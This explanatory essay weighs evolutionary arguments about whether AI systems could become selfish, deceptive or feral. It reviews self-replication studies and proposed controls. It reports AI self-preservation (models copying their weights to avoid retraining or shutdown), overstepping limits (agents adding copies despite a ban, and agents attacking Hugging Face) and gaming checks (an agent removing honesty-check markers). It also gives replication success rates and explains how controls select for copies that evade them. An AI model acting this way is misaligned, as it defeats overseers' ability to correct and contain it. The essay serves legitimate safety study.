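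Hendrycks was right about the ratings. Boudry and Friederich can cite the correction as support for their view, since it took days and needed no new regulation because OpenAI decided which version to run. But the correction came quickly because the flattery was so obvious that users publicly mocked it. A slight increase in flattery might have gone uncorrected, since the update did well in both the tests and the trial.

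This was mostly training rather than evolution, because the ratings adjusted a single set of weights. The events of that August were closer to selection between whole models. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and many users protested, including some who had become attached to the older model. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days and didn't retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. Hendrycks had written that people would become attached to charming AI systems and object to their destruction. GPT-4o's manner kept it running for about six months longer, without the model needing any wish to survive.

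The episode is still weak evidence for the evolution of selfishness. More copies of GPT-4o ran during those extra months, but as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, they led to no new variants. OpenAI also made the final decision on whether to keep the model running. For the trait to evolve further, developers would have to repeatedly build later models on whichever ones users refused to give up.

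Unlike this case, the simulated market that Pilgrim and colleagues built in 2026 ran over multiple generations. Accuracy rose when the market fined wrong answers and collapsed when it charged for tokens. Real customers presumably penalise both wrong answers and token use, since they notice some mistakes and always notice what they are charged.

Boudry also cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has pushed companies to improve alignment, the match between what AI does and what people intend. Newer models score higher on alignment tests, and the pressure to release them has given companies an incentive to build better alignment tools. This is evidence against the idea that competition always erodes safety, though its strength depends on how well the tests predict behaviour after release.

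### Failures that tests miss

Müller and colleagues consider it inevitable that people will judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, but this can miss rare catastrophic failures. A model that does something disastrous once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a failure. If people then use it a million times a day, it fails about 100 times a day. Selection doesn't help much, because 1,000 tests would seldom distinguish this model from one that fails once in a million uses.

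Boudry answers that breeders worked like this for thousands of years, selecting dogs by their looks and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich admit in their paper that such breeding sometimes went wrong, for example when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. The history of breeding is less reassuring than Boudry suggests, because a poisonous potato harms the people who eat it before farmers have planted it everywhere, while a company can release a model to millions of users on the same day.

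Müller and colleagues go too far when they call outward testing inevitable, because researchers can also measure a model's internal activity, which dog breeders had no comparable way to do. In Vo and colleagues' experiments with models that had learned to favour owls, these measurements revealed the preference even though it had disappeared from the models' answers. These methods are still limited, and finding a known preference for owls is much easier than finding a failure that nobody has thought of.

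### Learned or selected deception

Tests can miss a rare failure by chance, but a deceptive system would pass them by behaving better during the test than afterwards. Hendrycks compares this with human aggression, which has survived thousands of generations of punishment because many aggressive people restrain themselves when they might get caught. AI systems that behaved well only when observed would likewise escape the punishment that removed others.

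Boudry and Friederich find this circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness to survive must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how the selfishness arose. Their objection applies to deliberate scheming but not to deception without a motive. For example, the Avida programs that stopped reproducing when they received Ofria's test inputs had no selfishness to hide. The test had removed the programs that kept reproducing.

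*The Selfish Machine* adds a stricter requirement for deception to be Darwinian. AI systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry thinks the opposite is happening, because laboratories retrain models they catch deceiving people.

Retraining and testing can remove most deceptive agents and still leave the more skilled ones. If each round of tests eliminates 90% of the clumsy deceivers among a developer's agents but only 10% of the skilled ones, skilled deceivers will make up a growing share of the deceivers that remain.

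| | Honest | Clumsy deceivers | Skilled deceivers | Deceivers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 900 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| After one round | 900 | 9 | 9 | 2% |
| After two rounds | 900 | 1 | 8 | 1% |

Deception becomes rarer, as Boudry says. The remaining deceivers are also harder to catch, as Hendrycks says, because skilled ones go from a tenth of all deceivers to nearly nine-tenths. Skilled deceivers still don't become more common, because testing alone gives them no advantage over honest agents. They become more common only if deceiving people brings some benefit. If users liked them enough to give them 20% more copies per round, their numbers would grow by 8% per round despite the tests, from 10 to about 100 after 30 rounds.

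Boudry asks for evidence that deception is heritable and that deceptive agents leave more copies than honest ones over many generations. Nobody has found this in commercial AI. The closest case is a laboratory one, in which an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score for honesty by removing the markers that the checks relied on. This took two rewrites rather than thousands of generations because a language model made the changes. The agent had acquired a trait that fooled its breeders, but not a general drive to deceive.

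The deception observed in language models probably has an origin other than selection. Boudry, citing the AI safety researcher Séb Krier, attributes it to the human text the models learn from. A model placed in a story about a rogue AI continues with what a rogue AI would do, just as it declares undying love in a romance. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training.

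Whether deception comes from imitation or selection affects how we should expect it to develop, though it makes no difference to someone who loses money to a deceptive agent. A model that imitates deceptive characters should do so only in some contexts, and its deception should improve across generations only as its abilities grow. Selected deception would get better at evading whatever detection methods people used. Selection could also build on imitation, because language models have already learned how people deceive each other. It would only have to favour the variants that use this knowledge, whereas in moths and flukes deception had to evolve from nothing.

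### Selection on parts

Boudry's second essay puts the disagreement in terms of interests. A gene has something like an interest in deceiving predators, because it becomes more common if the deception works. Boudry says a deployed language model has no such interest, because deceiving anyone has no effect on its future propagation.

He supports this with Eric Drexler's view that selection in machine learning acts on components and training procedures, not on whole systems. Drexler also observes that many AI products now consist of dozens of specialised models, each started when needed, given a brief task and then shut down. There is no single lasting entity whose survival could be at stake. When the firm's agents finish a job, the session ends, and nothing in the process rewards an agent for prolonging it.

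The idea that AI development will produce unified agents with a will to live is open to a strong objection. Animals have such drives because whole animals had to survive to reproduce, whereas developers keep a training procedure because it lowers the loss.

Drexler's point is a weaker objection to selfish traits. Organisms are temporary too, and Boudry and Friederich themselves explain that biologists call genes "selfish" because genes outlast the bodies that carry them. Prompts, skills and adapters can also outlast the agents that use them. A skill that many agents copy could carry an instruction that harms its users, much as Tierra's parasites spread by using their neighbours' copying code. Drexler's point changes what we should look for, since the selfish unit might be a piece of text rather than a whole AI.

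Deceiving people can also help a deployed model spread. If users' ratings shape the next version, or customers renew their contracts because an agent exaggerated its results, a good impression leads to more copies. The connection is weak because prices, marketing and engineering also affect which models spread. Its future strength will depend on how much developers let ratings and sales determine what they build next.

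### Instrumental convergence

A better-known argument also predicts that AI will try to preserve itself, but it doesn't involve evolution. According to the idea of instrumental convergence, almost any goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and gain power, because these help it achieve the goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A robot sent for coffee would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if nobody had designed it to preserve itself.

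The two arguments rest on different assumptions:

| | Instrumental convergence | Selection for selfish traits |
|---|---|---|
| How many systems are needed? | One | A population that leaves copies |
| Is planning needed? | Yes | No |
| Why would a system preserve itself? | To achieve another goal | Because systems that did so left more copies |
| Could it happen in the first generation? | Yes | No, except by chance |

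Hendrycks prefers the evolutionary argument to instrumental convergence. People often illustrate instrumental convergence with an AI that takes over the world to make as many paperclips as possible. He thinks such an AI would do badly among rivals that didn't waste resources on paperclips. He instead describes "fitness convergence". If AI systems can edit their own values, those that care about anything besides spreading will lose to those that don't, until spreading is the only value left. This requires very strong competition and few limits on copying, so it describes a feral population better than today's market.

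*The Selfish Machine* sets instrumental convergence aside, and Boudry elsewhere calls it weak and speculative. He thinks AI systems have narrow goals tied to a context, and that a language model does nothing when nobody is using it. That describes a chatbot well, but it applies less to an agent with a command line and hours to finish a task.

A reader of Boudry's second essay raised the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents as a counterexample. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in August and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Nobody had bred them over many generations to break into computers. They apparently did it as a means to another end, which is much closer to instrumental convergence than to selection. Gaining access to do a task is still different from wanting to survive. But even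 if Boudry is right that developers are breeding docile AI, it could still behave harmfully in pursuit of an ordinary goal. And if agents that kept themselves running to finish a task also left more copies, and the copies inherited the habit, selection could then spread it.

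## How close are AI systems to reproducing without people?

AI systems can become feral only if they keep making copies of themselves without anyone's help. An agent would have to get hold of its weights, find a computer that can run them, start a working copy there and keep it running. To evolve, the copies would also have to pass on changes.

### What independent reproduction requires

Anyone, including an AI agent, can download the weights of an open model such as Alibaba's Qwen. The weights of closed models such as Claude and GPT stay on company servers, and agents running on those models normally can't read them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now encrypts that model's saved weights and has tightened access to them.

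Computing power is harder to get than open weights. Large models need GPUs, the specialised chips that data centres use for AI. An agent could rent them if it had money and could pass the provider's identity checks, or it could break into someone else's server. It would then have to move the weights and scaffold to that machine, install the right software and get the model to answer.

An AI copy running on rented hardware needs money for as long as it runs. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put the price of a GPU that can run a medium-sized Qwen model at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. A copy on a hijacked server avoids this expense but lasts only until the server's owner notices it.

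An agent inside an AI company would find the weights, the GPUs and a company already paying for computing in one place. Platformer quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate OpenAI's agents in August 2026, as saying that frontier agents will probably be able within six months to set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside their own company. This is her personal forecast, not a test result.

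### Testing the steps separately

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of these skills one at a time. Its benchmark, RepliBench (2025), has 20 groups of tasks that cover obtaining weights and computing power, copying a model onto that computing power and staying there. RepliBench reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups when it had ten attempts at each task.

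AISI has followed 11 of the groups over time. The best model succeeded less than 5% of the time in early 2023, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The leading models did best at getting money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new computers and keep their access.

A real system would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete the sequence about 13% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but each attempt would give people another chance to detect it. The tasks are also simplified, and AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself in reality.

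### Making a complete copy

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the whole process at once in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They defined self-replication as a system creating "a running, separated copy of itself" on a device it can access. The copy must have the same functions as the original and not depend on it.

Researchers tested 32 open models in the same scaffold and told each one to replicate itself in a new container, an isolated software environment that behaves like a separate computer. Each model had ten attempts. The researchers supplied the login details and a GPU but left out some of the software the copy would need. An attempt succeeded if the copy was running at the end and answered a greeting.

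Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded in seven of ten attempts. One model with 14 billion parameters (weights), small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Models with higher scores for general ability tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.69.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues made the task harder by withholding the login details, so the agent had to break into the other computer before it could set up a copy there. They told it to do both. The agent refused in many runs, and the paper's headline rates exclude those runs.

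| Model | Whose weights it copied | Working copies, excluding refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 (2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
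| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen models replicated themselves. The Claude and GPT models couldn't access their own weights, so the researchers gave them Qwen's to copy. The Claude and GPT results still show how quickly AI systems got better at copying a model. Opus 4 broke into the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies, so later systems improved mostly at installing and starting the model.

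The copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single instruction. The researchers then ended the experiment. In a larger set of runs, copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 9% of the time at the second step and 6% at the third. Each step had different targets, so the decline doesn't show that the copies were getting worse.

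### Copying without an instruction

These success rates measure how well a system can copy itself when asked, not whether it would do so unasked. AISI reported in December 2025 that there was not yet evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

In tests designed to provoke it, models have copied themselves, or tried to, without being told to. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Pan and colleagues describe a system that was working on an unrelated task, found signs that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself. These cases show that unprompted copying can happen, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

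Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave 21 models jobs in a simulated data centre without mentioning replication. In one job, an agent had to keep a service fast as demand rose, and it could do so by starting more copies of the service it ran on. More than half of the models tended to start more copies than they needed. Over ten trials, Qwen2.5-72B started 66 copies and exceeded the requirement every time. Claude Sonnet 4 started 20 and never exceeded it.

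This is closer to overusing resources than to escaping, because the agents had permission to add copies and the computers were already there. In a more worrying variation, the researchers forbade the agents to use the data centre's resources, which conflicted with the goal of keeping the service fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped adding copies, but Claude Sonnet 4, which had never started more copies than the original job needed, still added them in every trial despite the ban.

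METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation shared information, and that some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched these agents itself. METR describes cooperation among the agents, not reproduction, so the incident was not an example of heritable variation under selection.

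Redwood Research, a safety organisation, warns that ideas that spread among agents in this way could still end up in future models. This could happen, for example, if a developer trained a new model on records of what the agents had written. Passing on ideas like this would be a form of heredity even if no agent ever copied its weights.

### What the researchers supplied

Each test left out some of the obstacles that an agent would meet outside it.

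| Test | What researchers supplied | What an agent would face elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| RepliBench | Simplified tasks, one at a time | The whole sequence, with people trying to detect it |
| Pan and colleagues | Login details, a GPU and an instruction to replicate | No prepared computer and no invitation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Spare computers and permission to add copies | Rent, spending limits and an owner who checks |
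| Air and colleagues | The address of an undefended server with a simple flaw and a suitable GPU, and an instruction to attack it | A search for such a server, and defences once it found one |

How much these gifts matter depends on how many further copies each copy leaves before someone shuts it down. Call this number *R*. If a copy makes *n* attempts and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

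*R* = *pn*

If *R* is below 1, the copies die out, and a single founder leads on average to 1/(1 − *R*) copies in total, including itself. With the 6% success rate from the third step and ten attempts per copy, *R* is 0.6 and the average total is 2.5 copies. With 20 attempts per copy, *R* is 1.2 and the population grows.

Making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes in the experiments of Air and colleagues. They cite a security firm's estimate that companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in that time, which would put *R* at about 14. If servers like those in the test were common, the copies could therefore multiply very quickly.

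Few servers that are reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs, and real servers usually have defences. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers with GPUs is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory, but they didn't test whether agents could find them.

The defences may matter less than they did in May. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This ability isn't enough for it to reproduce, because it would still need its own weights, which are encrypted. It could install an open model instead, as Opus 4.6 did in the test, but the resulting Qwen agent would not inherit its hacking ability.

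### From copies to a lineage

Copying without variation is not evolution, however many copies are made. Along the chain from Canada to India, the weights, scaffold and instruction stayed the same. Copies in these experiments did differ in small details of how agents had installed them, but nobody tested whether these differences persisted or affected a copy's ability to reproduce.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) looked for forms of replication that do allow evolution. In the simplest, a tiny language model writes a short program, and running that program trains a new model that can write the same program again. Copying mistakes act as mutations. In the first lineage, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring programs were exact copies, and all the others failed, because almost any mistake breaks a program.

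Hintze then added comments, text that the computer ignores. One model misspelled a word in a comment and still worked, and all 20 of its offspring inherited the misspelling, which showed heredity. To show selection, Hintze started a population of 100 models that copied themselves badly. Only 5.5% of their offspring were exact copies. The models that copied themselves more accurately and using fewer resources left more working descendants. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies.

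So language models can evolve by natural selection, but the ones in this study had about 27,000 weights and could do little except copy themselves. The study's newest evidence about large models is that they can write such programs. Five of nine leading models in late 2026 wrote one that worked for at least two generations, as did two open models with around 30 billion parameters. None of the smaller models that Hintze ran locally succeeded.

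Hintze tried evolving weights directly by letting small models copy their own weights with random changes and selecting them for success at a simple game. Some populations died out as harmful mutations accumulated, and the others improved only slightly. In 12 populations, a mutation disabled the step that produced mutations. Models that copied themselves exactly then took over, because mutations no longer damaged their offspring. Unlike an organism, a program can reduce its mutation rate to zero, which stops it from evolving.

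Hintze also tried to reproduce a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by training a blank model on text that the parent wrote. After two days of training on a powerful rented GPU, which cost $100 to $200, the child had about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Training a population of 100 better children would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Hintze concludes that, for now, large, capable models are not on course to evolve this way.

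The conclusion is convincing for weights but too narrow for agents, which can copy their weights exactly and still pass on an altered prompt, a new skill or a longer file of notes. Hintze mentions another untested combination, in which a model copies its weights and then fine-tunes the copy on text that offspring also inherit and that can vary. Neither combination would require training a model from scratch. The chain experiment had self-copying but no useful variation. The *Pokémon* agents inherited edited scaffolds but relied on people to copy them.

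### Has self-replication already happened?

Müller and colleagues appear to have given two different answers. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they said in their April 2026 paper that no known agent could fully replicate itself. In their July reply to Boudry, they wrote that AI systems had "already achieved self-replication without explicit prompting" and had copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

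New evidence explains only part of the change between April and July. The study by Air and colleagues came out in May, but Pan and colleagues had published theirs more than a year before the April paper. The April and July statements are compatible if "full" self-replication includes finding and maintaining the computers that the copies need, which no system has done. The July statement covers only making a working copy on a computer that researchers had prepared.

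In their main experiment, Pan and colleagues told the systems to replicate, so "without explicit prompting" applies only to the separate cases in which a system reacted to a planned shutdown. The copying in the May study was unauthorised only within the exercise, because the researchers had set up the servers and ordered the attack.

Müller and colleagues had compared AI with COVID-19, using the phrase "Wuhan moment" of evolvable AI. In their July reply, they also accept Boudry's objection that the coronavirus already had a long history of evolution in animals, and add that AI may be only beginning such a history. They say they meant that experts knew before the pandemic how animal viruses could reach people, and that stricter regulation could have limited those routes.

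Read that way, the comparison is a reason to act early, but it isn't evidence that the danger is near, so it doesn't answer Boudry's point about timing. To answer it, Müller and colleagues rely on the replication studies, the rapid improvement of models, and the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm.

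### A major transition in evolution

Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith made the idea of major transitions famous in a 1995 book. These are rare changes in how life stores and passes on information, or in what counts as an individual. For example, when cells that had lived alone began to reproduce as parts of a body, selection began to act on whole bodies. Language was another major transition, because it let people inherit knowledge as well as genes.

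Müller and colleagues think that AI could be the next major evolutionary transition. The Brighter Side of News lists the early signs they see: AI systems are becoming more complex, adapters and merged models provide new forms of heredity, and teams of agents are starting to work as larger units. The last sign is the weakest, because a team that works together is not a unit of selection unless whole teams leave copies. If the software firm copied its most successful team whole, the team would be closer to being such a unit, but the firm would still be doing the copying.

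The paper names two thresholds that AI has not crossed. One is self-maintenance, since people still provide the power, hardware and repairs. Self-maintenance can't require complete independence, because no organism has that. As Hintze points out, viruses use their host's machinery, and people need nutrients that they can't make. Control over an AI population depends on whether people could withdraw what it needs. They can cut off a single rented server, but stopping the copies would be much harder if they were scattered across thousands of computers with different owners.

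The other threshold is open-ended evolution, in which new and useful traits keep appearing with no built-in end. According to The Brighter Side of News, the authors think deployment policy still limits this. Technical obstacles seem to limit it too. Hintze's weight-copying populations stalled or stopped mutating even though nobody had restricted them, and most of the self-improving agents people have bred so far have levelled off.

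### People and AI as one unit

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey asks whether a different transition could occur, in which people and AI together become a new, higher-level unit of selection. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) distinguishes this kind of transition from those that change only how information is stored and passed on. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, are a precedent for separate organisms becoming one unit. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria, but mitochondria now reproduce only inside cells.

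For natural selection to act on pairs made up of a person and an AI system, Lewontin's conditions require that the pairs differ, leave different numbers of new pairs, and resemble the pairs they came from. A child would need to receive a copy of a parent's AI, including what it had learned. If some families' assistants then helped them raise more children, those assistants would spread along with the families.

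Present AI systems are far from being inherited within families as mitochondria are. Millions of people use the same model, parents and children choose their assistants separately, and companies replace models many times within one human generation. Selection on families would also be slow. If an assistant could also spread through downloads, a trait that made it popular with strangers could become common long before any effect on the number of children mattered. Mitochondria have almost no way to spread other than from mother to child.

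Müller and colleagues fear an ecosystem scenario in which AI reproduces separately from people and may compete with them for resources. In Rainey's scenario, an AI could reproduce only if its human partner had children, so harming that partner would usually reduce the AI's fitness. But an AI that persuaded people to have more children than they wanted would also spread.

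## How could people keep control of AI reproduction?

The firm's ten coding agents stopped evolving as soon as they lost any one of replication, variation, heredity or selection. Reliably blocking one of these four conditions is therefore enough to prevent uncontrolled evolution. Müller and colleagues propose measures for three of them. They want people to control replication, developers to treat model variants as "genetic material", and selection to stop rewarding deception. Limiting how far an agent may rewrite itself would act on the fourth, variation.

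### Approval before copying

According to The Brighter Side of News, the PNAS paper calls for a person to approve any deployment of an AI system and any attempt by a system to host itself. Rana and Singh propose similar conditions for release: an agent must run in a sandbox, and it must not acquire cloud computing on its own or deploy itself unsupervised. In practice, a developer would have to keep payment details and server passwords away from its agents and maintain a list of every running copy.

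Asking a person to approve each copy would be impractical for a company that starts thousands of instances in an afternoon. The company could instead approve a limit in advance, such as 200 copies on its own servers, and have the servers block any more.

Cadotte argues that controls must cover every route by which an agent can leave descendants that inherit its traits. A ban on copying weights would not be enough, because an agent could also start a fresh instance of the same model and pass on its instructions and notes, or write the code for a successor. Covering every route is hard if nobody can list them. Boudry doubts that anyone before 2020 could have listed every way a new disease might reach people, and he expects the routes to feral AI to be just as hard to foresee.

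Approval rules have almost no effect on open-weight models. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it in a scaffold that doesn't require approval, and the developer won't know. The remaining control lies with whoever owns the GPUs, since a cloud company can still check who is renting them and close an account.

### Records of what copies inherit

Müller and colleagues also want developers to review adapters and merged models and record where they came from. Rana and Singh would extend the records to prompts, memories, tool libraries, reward models (which score another model's answers during training) and the settings under which an agent runs. They also want each variant to have a digital signature that someone can revoke, so that servers could refuse to run variants whose signatures had been revoked. If one of the firm's agents picked up a harmful instruction, the firm could look up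 which other agents had copied the same notes and shut them all down.

Cadotte compares controls on inheritance to the way an animal's body restricts its cells. A skin cell can leave many descendants, but its mutations never reach the animal's young, because only eggs and sperm carry genes to the next generation. A developer could similarly let agents make as many temporary copies as a job needs, delete whatever the copies write, and pass on only prompts and notes that someone has reviewed. This would lose some useful lessons, and it wouldn't limit the damage temporary copies could do while they ran, just as a cancer can kill an animal without passing to its offspring.

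For open models, these records depend on what people choose to disclose, and most models on Hugging Face have no named parent. Anyone can run an unsigned variant on a computer that doesn't check signatures.

### Limits on self-modification

The strictest limit would allow only exact copies, which can't evolve. Such a rule is easy to check, because software can compute a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint. But the rule would have to cover not just weights but also prompts, notes and skills, which developers want their agents to improve.

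A looser rule would let agents suggest changes to themselves, but people, or a program the agents can't edit, would decide which to accept. The agents must also be unable to remove this approval step. Cadotte warns that an inherited change can remove a limit on reproduction. If the approval step is part of the scaffold's code and an agent deletes it, as one in the Darwin Gödel Machine deleted its markers, the agent's copies won't have it either. Keeping the approval step on the server would prevent this.

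A developer can impose these limits only on the copies it runs. People who download the weights can fine-tune them, merge them or write a new scaffold around them.

### Changes to what spreads

Müller and colleagues propose routine testing for deception so that selection works against it. A developer would have to test each new variant before copying it and refuse to copy any that failed. Rana and Singh add independent logs of high-risk actions and shutdown tests that developers specify in advance. The shutdown tests would check whether agents still accept correction in conditions unlike those they were trained for.

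Testing redirects evolution but doesn't stop it, because variants that behave well only during tests can still spread, as Ofria's Avida programs did. Developers can also change the rewards by scoring agents automatically or by counting a request for permission as part of a job.

After a developer releases a model's weights, whoever runs the copies decides which ones to keep. A spammer, for example, has no reason to discard a variant for deceiving people.

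### Imperfect control and selection for escape

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the PNAS paper calls for "absolute and complete" human control of AI reproduction. The paper argues that any weaker control selects most strongly for traits that get around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

In an invented example, a million ordinary copies of a feral agent are running on the internet, along with 100 copies of a resistant variant that is better at hiding. In each round, defenders remove 99% of the ordinary copies and 90% of the resistant ones. Each survivor then makes 20 copies and stops running.

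| Round | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,100 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 200 | 200,200 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 400 | 40,400 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 800 | 8,800 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 320 | 3,200 | 3,520 |
| 6 | 64 | 6,400 | 6,464 |

The control selects for copies that escape it. A resistant copy is ten times as likely to survive a round, so the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies rises tenfold each round. Defenders who looked only at the total number of copies would see it fall by more than 99% in four rounds and might conclude that they were winning.

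However, imperfection alone doesn't explain why the control fails. If defenders remove a share *c* of a variant's copies and each survivor makes *n* new ones, the variant shrinks only if

*n*(1 − *c*) < 1

If each survivor makes 20 copies, defenders have to remove more than 95% of them to make the population shrink. If they removed 96% of the resistant copies instead of 90%, each resistant copy would leave 0.8 copies on average, and both variants would die out. Selection would still favour resistance, because the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies would quadruple each round even as the numbers of both fell.

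Defenders could get the same result by making copying harder, for example through stricter identity checks for renting GPUs. If each survivor could make only eight copies, removing 90% of the resistant copies would be enough. Control can therefore be imperfect, as long as every variant that can arise leaves fewer than one surviving copy on average.

This includes variants that don't exist yet. If a million ordinary copies each leave 0.2 copies on average, the lineage will total 1.25 million copies before it dies out. If one copy in a million turns into a variant that can grow despite the control, the chance of at least one appearing is about 71%. If the lineage starts with 1,000 copies instead, the chance is about 0.1%. Early action therefore also makes such a variant less likely to appear.

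Cadotte shows that an unauthorised population can persist even if every lineage in it is shrinking, as long as new lineages keep arriving. Suppose authorised systems leak ten unauthorised copies per round, and each unauthorised copy leaves an average of 0.8 copies in the next round. The unauthorised population then settles at 50. If the authorised population keeps growing and leaks copies in proportion to its size, the unauthorised population grows without limit.

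### Antibiotics, smallpox and malware

Antibiotics select for escape because they kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant strains to cause later infections. But imperfect control worked against smallpox. Boudry mentions it, the only human disease people have eradicated, to show how hard eradication is. The campaign never vaccinated everyone, but vaccination and the isolation of patients reduced the average number of people each patient infected to below one, and no variant escaped the vaccine. Smallpox also had no animal hosts from which it could return, so there was no continuing supply of the kind Cadotte describes.

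Boudry considers computer viruses the closest analogue to feral AI. Some viruses can mutate their own code, yet decades of competition between attackers and defenders have produced no truly catastrophic outcome. He expects feral AI to lead to a similar arms race, in which well-aligned AI systems help people hunt down the feral ones.

The history of malware is only partly reassuring. People write most new malware, so a virus usually stops improving when its author loses interest or is arrested. An AI agent that could rewrite itself wouldn't need an author to keep improving. But a virus can run unnoticed on an ordinary laptop, whereas a large language model needs expensive hardware. Hintze thinks this would make the secret spread of a current large model easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms could change that.

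Boudry also points out that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. But a parasite dies if it kills all its hosts, whereas a feral AI would depend more on computers and electricity than on any particular person's health. In a footnote to his earlier essay, Boudry concedes that humans drove several large animal species to extinction, but adds that feral AI, unlike early humans, would face capable rivals in benign AI. For now, those rivals would have a large advantage, because AI companies have far more computing power than an escaped agent could easily rent or steal.

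### An evolvability assessment

Regulators can't apply any of these controls without knowing which systems need them. In July 2026, Rana and Singh proposed adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to ordinary AI risk management. Assessors would check the whole system around a model for five properties.

The table applies them to two hypothetical systems. One is a chatbot with fixed weights, no tools and no memory between conversations. The other is one of the firm's coding agents, now with lasting memory and permission to start helper agents.

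| Property | Static chatbot | Agent with lasting memory |
|---|---|---|
| Replicates or creates instances autonomously | No, the company starts every instance | Yes, it starts helpers |
| Has prompts, memories, tools or code that persist and can pass to copies | Only its fixed prompt and weights | Yes, helpers receive its notes and skills |
| Has ways of producing variants | No | Yes, it edits its notes and writes new tools |
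| Faces selection | Weakly, when users switch to other models | Yes, the firm copies agents whose work customers accept |
| Has access to its environment | No | Yes, through a command line and a browser |

Selection can hardly act on the chatbot until its developer releases a new version. The agent has all five properties, so the firm would have to keep lineage records for it and meet the conditions for release. The firm could still sell the agent if helpers ran only in a sandbox, every version of the notes had a revocable signature, and the agent couldn't rent servers.

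The assessment seems useful, but an auditor would need more detail to apply it. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, yet their conditions for release are mostly prohibitions, with no figure for how much memory or how many copies make a system evolvable. Many commercial coding agents already have tools, memory and paying customers, so autonomous replication would be the main criterion separating risky systems from ordinary ones. But the firm's original ten agents evolved even though the firm did all the copying. An assessment that required autonomous replication would miss breeder scenarios, which Müller and colleagues think can also go wrong.

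### The precautionary principle

Müller and colleagues, in their July reply to Boudry, call for immediate regulation on the basis of the precautionary principle. They argue that because some experts think AI could cause human society to collapse, it is unacceptable to plan for anything but the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They add that AI development is opaque and could accelerate itself, so nobody should be very confident about how much time is left.

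Boudry objects that the principle counts the harm a technology might do but not the harm of going without it. He blames it for tens of thousands of premature deaths from fossil-fuel pollution that nuclear power could have prevented, and for cases of blindness that Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, could have prevented. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots.

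But he and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a long-standing critic of the principle, both accept that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment. He doubts that AI experts are the right people to judge the risk, because judging it also requires knowing what it means for a system to have goals or interests, a question psychologists and biologists have studied. This is a weak reply to the PNAS paper, since two of its three authors are evolutionary biologists.

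The 1992 Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle covers only "cost-effective measures", so it doesn't ignore costs as much as Boudry suggests. Müller and colleagues recommend planning for the worst outcome, which goes further than the Rio wording.

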